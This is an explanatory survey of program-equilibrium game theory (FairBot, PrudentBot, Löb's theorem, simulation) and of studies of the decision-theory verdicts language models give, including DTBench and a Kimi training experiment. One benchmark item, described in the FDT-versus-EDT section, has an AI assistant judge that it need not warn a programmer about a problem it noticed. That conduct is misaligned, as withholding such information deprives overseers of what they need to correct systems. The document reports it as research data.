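FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if and only if the axioms of Peano arithmetic prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot is unexploitable, because there is no proof that an opponent that defects against it will cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they presented a version of this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to defect.

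Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and let □C mean, as before, that the axioms prove C. If there is a proof of C, each FairBot has the proof it needs that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The axioms prove this implication, □C → C. Löb's theorem states that whenever the axioms prove □C → C, they also prove C, so both FairBots cooperate.

Even if everything the axioms prove is true, they do not prove □C → C for every sentence C. If they proved it for a false sentence such as 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem they would also prove 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

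The proof of Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Applied to the FairBots, and following the outline that Critch and colleagues give, it goes like this:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if the axioms prove Ψ, both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose the axioms prove Ψ. Then they prove that if Ψ is provable, both FairBots cooperate. They also prove that Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. So they prove that both FairBots cooperate.
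3. A proof that both cooperate is enough to make both cooperate. Combined with step 2, this means that if the axioms prove Ψ, both FairBots cooperate.
4. But that is just what Ψ states. The axioms can carry out all the reasoning so far, so they prove Ψ.
5. By step 3, both FairBots cooperate.

The argument uses only one fact about FairBot, that it cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The argument therefore also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. It doesn't show that they defect, because FairBot does not act on proofs of defection. Critch and colleagues describe a more trusting program, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two CUPODs each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect.

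FairBot's behavior conflicts with CDT. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms. Once one of them has proved that the other will cooperate, printing "defect" would have no causal effect on the other and would seem to raise its own payoff from 3 to 4. Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of the payoffs to take the largest, also implies defecting. But a program that followed this requirement would defect, so the other could not prove that it cooperates. The first two wishes therefore conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs if the program has to work out what its opponent will do before it acts. Someone who follows CDT can still choose to submit a program like FairBot, just as they can choose to build a system that pays the driver.

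### PrudentBot

FairBot fails to grant the fourth wish. It can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 3 when it could have had 4. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot;
- Peano arithmetic, together with the assumption that it is consistent, proves that the opponent will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

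CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. FairBot passes the second test, but only because of the added assumption that the axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it, so a proof that FairBot defects has to assume consistency.

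Once FairBot has passed the second test, each program needs only a proof that the other will cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before. PrudentBot also passes its own second test, so two PrudentBots cooperate. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
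| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Consider a simpler program that cooperates or defects based only on what the axioms prove about how its opponent will treat it, without checking how the opponent treats DefectBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that no such program can both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that X is such a program and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must then have found a proof that X cooperates with it. The axioms can verify that this proof exists, so they prove that FairBot cooperates with X. They also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X's move depends only on such proofs, X must treat the two opponents alike and cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

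Some people will think that cooperating with CooperateBot is a virtue. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replies with a joke about the common cold. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it is "cooperating", yet nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting their friends. This reply is fair if CooperateBot's payoffs matter to nobody. If they do matter, the payoff table omits part of what is at stake, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

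### The wish that cannot be added

No program can meet the stronger goal of doing at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while DefectBot gets 4. If X is DefectBot, then CliqueBot gets 4.

This opponent resembles the decision problems built against one particular theory, and considering only modal agents would exclude it but not every opponent of its kind. Modal agents are programs whose action depends only on what is provable about how the opponent will act towards them and towards certain simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it reacts to how the opponent's code is written. Whenever two modal agents act differently towards a third, some modal opponent favours one of them.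 For example, a modal opponent could cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 3 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes PrudentBot as dominating FairBot, but that is true only if one leaves out opponents like this.

A weaker wish also fails. It asks a program to win cooperation from every opponent that would cooperate with at least one program. Arbital uses an opponent called TrollBot to show that this wish conflicts with unexploitability:

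1. TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if the axioms prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot.
2. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, so the wish requires our program to win its cooperation too.
3. Our program can do that only by cooperating with DefectBot, which makes it exploitable.

A program can satisfy all four of the original wishes because they concern only how an opponent treats the program itself. TrollBot rewards a program for how it treats a third program, and it can reward behavior that another wish forbids.

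JustBot cooperates with a program if and only if the axioms prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. But JustBot and FairBot make the same move against any given opponent, and a modal agent must treat two such programs alike. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot therefore cooperates with JustBot too, and one that defects against FairBot gets no cooperation from JustBot. So no modal agent can exploit JustBot, which means none can exploit every exploitable program.

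Even the second wish is too strong if it covers every program that would reciprocate. WaitFairBot resembles FairBot, but proving that it cooperates requires adding a long series of consistency assumptions to the axioms. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports, with only a proof sketch, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with versions of WaitFairBot that need enough of these assumptions. PrudentBot therefore satisfies the second wish for a wide range of programs, but not all.

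It is plausible that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one will meet in practice, which are unlikely to include TrollBot or JustBot. But nobody has turned this idea into a precise standard that PrudentBot meets, and a later comment on Arbital's page expresses doubt that any deeply useful standard of this kind exists.

### Programs with limited time

FairBot and PrudentBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots that consider only proofs of at most k characters will cooperate if k is large enough. The same holds for two differently written programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each considers longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. How large k must be is unknown, and Levine lists this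 as an open problem.

A program with a small k can miss obvious facts. A CUPOD that considers only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proof lengths, and Critch and colleagues listed whether such a version exists as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof will fail, and that this proof may be longer than any the opponent considered. How much longer depends on an unsolved problem about how briefly a set of axioms can prove that it has no short contradictions. The claim that all four wishes can be granted is therefore secure for idealised programs, but less so for programs that could actually be run.

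Duclaux and colleagues settled, with a computer-checked proof, what happens when a FairBot with limited proofs meets a CUPOD with the same limit. CUPOD's code is FairBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. The two words play symmetrical roles in the programs' proof system, so exchanging them turns any valid proof into another of the same length. FairBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, so one program cooperates and the other defects. Because FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

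### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating further. Every earlier program in the chain copies that result, so both players cooperate.

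A player who submits DefectBot instead gets an average of

4ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε

which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most ⅔. ε-grounded FairBot is therefore in equilibrium with itself, and it is easy to write. But it is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Oesterheld proves that ε-grounded FairBot and the original FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, because the original version rejects programs that sometimes cooperate with DefectBot. The revised version accepts opponents that provably defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and cooperation follows if θ is at most 1 − ε. Players who choose different methods can therefore still cooperate, which satisfies much of the second wish.

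Tennenholtz had already shown that, with suitable limits on which programs the players may submit, program equilibria can achieve exactly those payoffs that players can reach by choosing independently and that give each player at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as possible, and it is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above. But Tennenholtz's proof relies on programs that compare code, as CliqueBot does. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study which payoffs programs can achieve by simulating each other instead.

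The answer depends on whether the programs share random numbers. If they do, they can use them to agree on how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. Each program simulates everyone's behaviour in the earlier rounds and responds to it, for example by punishing a defector. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because it has no information about how many rounds will follow. Simulation can then support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff.

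Without shared random numbers, the programs cannot achieve some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾, using its random numbers so that each of the other programs has at most a ¾ chance of seeing a defection in its simulations. These chances are independent, so both programs see a defection at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then gets more than 10 on average, with 10.75 if each of the other programs responds to a defection by hiring a lawyer and about 10.66 if each responds by defecting. Cooper and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives all three pirates 10 if the programs can examine one another only by simulation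 and cannot punish a defector by refusing to halt.

Shared random numbers are unnecessary in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games, simulation can support any payoffs that are achievable by independent choices and above everyone's minimax. The prisoner's dilemma above is such a game, since defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts 3 from the other player's.

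Running more than one simulation can also help. In another of their examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, which doubles it. The second player can then keep all $6 or return $4. If the first player's program runs one simulation and sends the money only if it sees $4 come back, the second player does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. That earns an average of

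¾ × (¾ × $2 + ¼ × $6) = $2.25

compared with $2 for always being fair. If the program runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same policy earns only $1.69, and no amount of greed pays. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support in general, without shared random numbers, is still an open question.

Proofs and simulations both require access to the program the opponent will actually use. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that in this case, every equilibrium in which neither player randomises over programs leads to an outcome that is already an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect.

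## What verdicts trained language models give

Unlike FairBot, whose programmer decides how it will choose, a large language model has no decision theory written into it. Developers train the model to continue existing text and then to produce answers that earn high scores, and any tendency to take one box or two is usually a by-product. To find out a model's tendencies, researchers describe cases to it and record its answers.

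### The DTBench questions

DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, tests language models with 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents, such as copies of it, do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created the benchmark, and Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

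The benchmark has 407 capability questions, with answers that experts accept regardless of which decision theory they favour. For example, a question might ask what CDT recommends in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The right answer is that CDT recommends defecting, even if the person answering would cooperate. Random guessing scores 40%, and the best possible score should be close to 100% because a second expert checked every answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

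The other 130 questions ask for the model's own view, such as whether one should take one box, and theorists disagree about the answers. An answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. The usual summary is the share of answers that match EDT's recommendations, which does not measure correctness.

### More capable models side with EDT

The makers of DTBench first reported in 2024 that models with higher capability scores more often side with EDT against CDT. In 2026 they found that the relationship is almost a straight line for Anthropic's models and much looser for OpenAI's. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect line:

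| Preference against CDT correlated with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena, a general measure of capability | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The correlation with DTBench capability is about 0.8 across all companies, and still 0.78 without Anthropic's models. Anthropic found the same trend in its own decision theory evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, and again when it evaluated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its *System Card* (2026).

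One possible explanation is that all models lean equally towards EDT, but weaker models often fail to work out what EDT recommends. The benchmark includes groups of questions about a single scenario, which were used to test this. A model's overall capability still predicted its verdict on a scenario after controlling for how well it answered the capability questions about that scenario, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

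Other explanations concern training. Anthropic may train its models on a lot of text from LessWrong, where many people favour taking one box, and other companies may train on the output of Anthropic's models. Nobody has shown which explanation is right. Among Anthropic's main models, the newer ones are both more capable and have a stronger preference against CDT, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the preference comes from greater capability or from something else that changed steadily from one model to the next.

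The wording of the question also affects the answer. In a separate test of models' philosophical views, Fable 5 took both boxes with the default prompt, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Taking both boxes was the most popular answer in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, with about 39%, so the model's default answer may have been partly a report of expert opinion.

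### One box, smoking and one third

In early 2026 a contributor to LessWrong asked seven models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box and gave heads a probability of 1/3. Six then said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, though Kimi was not confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

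Whether any theory endorses all three answers depends on how one fills in the details:

- **EDT** in its simplest form recommends one box but not smoking, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares the tickle defence reverses both verdicts. EDT also pairs badly with a probability of 1/3.
- **CDT** recommends smoking and pairs well with 1/3. It recommends one box only if the agent may be the predictor's simulation.
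- **FDT** recommends one box and smoking, and its updateless form is compatible with either answer about heads.

FDT is the most straightforward fit, but a causal decision theorist who accepts Neal's argument about simulations could give the same three answers.

A follow-up question suggests that some of the models weren't applying any of these theories. It replaced the million with $1,001, so that the opaque box could contain only $1 more than the transparent one. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, Gemini became much less confident in taking one, and Qwen again declined to answer. Both DeepSeek and Grok worked out the averages for a predictor with 99% accuracy:

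One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

DeepSeek took both boxes and Grok still took one. At that accuracy EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both, so Grok's answer matches none of them. EDT and FDT would recommend taking one box only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time.

This was an informal exercise, and the contributor noted that slight wording changes altered the models' stated confidence. The smoking questions also came in the same conversations as the earlier ones, so a model's first answers could have influenced its later ones.

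### Whether the models follow EDT or FDT

DTBench cannot settle which alternative to CDT a model favours, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of its questions. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation of that model, criticises the score for also rewarding EDT's advice not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The benchmark's makers replied that they included very few problems of this kind, because defenders of EDT deny that it gives this advice in realistic versions. A few questions on cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging do separate ordinary EDT from updateless theories.

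Even if a model gave EDT's answer every time, its answers would therefore be little evidence of whether it would follow FDT where the two differ. The commentary suggests that the trend in Anthropic's models is really towards some other pattern of decisions, which the benchmark measures badly. If that pattern were FDT, the models should depart from EDT mainly where FDT does.

Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not consistently give EDT's answer. Cooper first set aside 16 that also depend on something other than decision theory. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same. That left 17 questions:

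| How the theories compare on the question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| The question mentions EDT by name, and EDT and FDT differ | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

On 13 of the 17, Opus 4.7 departed from FDT as well as from EDT. This counts against the idea that a hidden commitment to FDT explains most of the shortfall. It is weaker evidence about updatelessness, because the benchmark has so few questions on updatelessness that two could be a large share of them. The benchmark's makers plan to add more. They do not expect to add a test that separates FDT from an updateless version of EDT, because it is hard to construct cases where everyone would agree that the two differ.

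When asked which decision theory they accept, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples, and Opus 4.7 says that it does not endorse EDT. But a model can name a theory without applying it to unfamiliar cases. In one of Cooper's 13 questions, which has the structure of a smoking lesion problem, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking.

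### Playing against a similar model

Models also give verdicts by playing games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions did not mention how similar the players were, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model its similarity to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

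Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and cooperation became universal among them between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further, a pattern that is hard to justify under any decision theory.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest, because a similar player would probably make the same choice. EDT supports this argument, but how similar the players must be for it to recommend cooperating depends on what the other player does when similarity doesn't lead them to the same choice. In the payoffs Oesterheld used for games between programs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator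 0. Suppose that similarity makes the other player choose the same option with probability s.

If the other player otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 4(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 2/3. If the other player otherwise defects, defecting is always worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues found that models most often made the second assumption, and that some models cooperated much less when the instructions described differences between the players instead of similarities. If the probabilities stay the same, none of the theories recommends changing one's choice because of that description.

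A model that cooperates with copies of itself might just favour its own kind. Cuhel, Za and Panos tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, which fits reasoning from correlation better than loyalty to copies. But the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different families of models, so they do not all reach the same verdict from the correlation.

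### Training Kimi to defect

An experiment on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 shows how training can change these verdicts without anyone teaching the model about decision theory. The researchers gave Kimi prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself, with the same weights and the same instructions. The story varied. In one version, two vendors each decided whether to hold or slash their prices. The payoffs were:

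| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Kimi defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A model that cooperates gives up one point so that its copy gets two. In a sample from the start of training, Kimi first reasoned that cutting prices was better whatever the other vendor did. It then reasoned that an identical model would make the same choice, and kept its price the same.

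The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt. They graded each one by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose k of the 16 responses cooperate. The grades are:

Cooperating: −1 + 2(k − 1)/15

Defecting: 2k/15

Defecting always earns 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than cooperating. If 12 of the 16 responses cooperate, the cooperators get 0.47 and the defectors 1.60, while the group's average is 0.75. The training method therefore makes defecting more likely and cooperating less likely. An extra defector lowers the group's average, but the method subtracts that average from every grade, so this loss doesn't discourage defection. Training moves the model from always cooperating, which would earn every response 1, towards always defecting, which earns every response 0. If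 all 16 responses choose the same option, they all match the average and the method reinforces none of them.

Training converged after 70 steps. When asked outside the game which decision theory is correct, the trained Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as the original model had, in 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net shift to CDT was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

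The researchers warn that they designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on dilemmas against its own copies. They may train it in more general multi-agent settings, where the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier, although the total amount of training could be far larger. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect in those settings, and they note that training a model directly towards the desired verdicts might easily override the effect.

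One reader of the results, who generally prefers FDT, thinks that FDT probably recommends defecting in this setting too. A possible reason is that the grading makes every response exactly average whether they all cooperate or all defect, so a model that cared only about reinforcement would gain nothing from joint cooperation. The reader still finds the shift towards CDT unsurprising, because CDT offers the simplest argument for defecting.

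### What learning from rewards can lead to

Learning from rewards can favour CDT's choices even when the agent has no views about decision theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents that estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The opaque box holds 10 when full and the transparent box always holds 5. The average rewards are:

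One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

An agent that takes one box 90% of the time averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it learns to take both more often. As it takes one box less often, both averages fall, but taking both boxes always averages 5 more. The agent ends up earning 5 per round, although always taking one box would earn it 10.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If such an agent's policy settles, and the agent explores enough for its estimates to become accurate, then the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no action would earn more than the ones the agent takes, given that policy. Otherwise the estimates would eventually reflect the better action and the policy would change. When an agent plays a game against an opponent with the same policy, only a Nash equilibrium is ratifiable, and in the prisoner's dilemma that means always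 defecting. The theorem doesn't cover the method used on Kimi, which reinforces whole responses without estimating the value of each action. But the cause is similar, because both methods compare actions while the policy behind the other player's choices stays nearly fixed.

The same kind of agent can learn to take one box if the predictor works differently. Suppose she predicts each actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she fails to predict. Then the money is usually there only when the agent takes one box, so taking one box has the higher average payoff in the agent's records. An agent that stops exploring can also settle on one box, because it never finds out that taking both would earn more.

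Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't follow that policy, so its policy keeps changing. Agents that randomise more smoothly do better in a version where meeting Death is worth 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, and surviving is worth 10. They usually find the best policy, going to Aleppo two times in three, if their randomness declines slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which such agents almost certainly never settle, although a ratifiable policy exists.

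Driverless cars could face this problem in practice. Suppose a car company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, when other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Careful driving may do better in the test. But once people know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. A test that varies single actions cannot measure this effect of being known to follow a policy. An agent can take the effect into account if it learns the value of whole policies. Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues shows that such agents tend towards the policy EDT ranks highest among those they consider.

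### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesian agents also evaluate whole policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. When it makes an observation, it also records the value at stake in the possibilities that the observation rules out, which helps keep its later choices consistent with its original plan.

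*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working program of this kind, for simple one-step problems. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, the expected payoff in dollars is 10α for always taking only the opaque box and 10(1 − α) + 1 for always taking both. The agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which was the choice with the higher expected payoff in each case.

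The agent takes one box because it compares policies and, in its model of the problem, the prediction can depend on the policy. An ordinary agent that compared policies with the same model would also take one box. The result does not show that an agent can learn to take one box, because the programmers gave this one the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, leaving it nothing to learn.

In another of the paper's experiments, where the agent does learn, planning for the worst case protected against a bad prior but reduced performance when the prior was good. The agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it plays the better machine. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4%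 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

### Choosing verdicts by choosing rewards

A developer who wants a model to cooperate with its copies could reward each response with its group's average instead of comparing it with that average. In the Kimi game the average is k/16, so policies that cooperate more would get higher rewards. The game's payoffs would stay the same, but training would favour the opposite verdict. A developer's choice of grading method therefore influences a model's decision theory, perhaps unintentionally.

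The person or program that gives the rewards may also rely on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and shows that their behaviour can depend on both their own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who hasn't seen inside the opaque box might use EDT to estimate what each choice is worth. Taking one box would then score higher, so even an agent that follows CDT would do it. If the overseer instead counts the money afterwards, taking both boxes adds $1,000 to the score whatever the prediction was, and the agent's choice depends on its own theory.

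Rewarding a model for the right answers to a list of cases does not ensure that it will treat similar cases alike. Before training, Kimi never said that it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. After training, it said so in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. Its reasoning in those samples tended to accept the view, common on LessWrong, that cooperating is rational.
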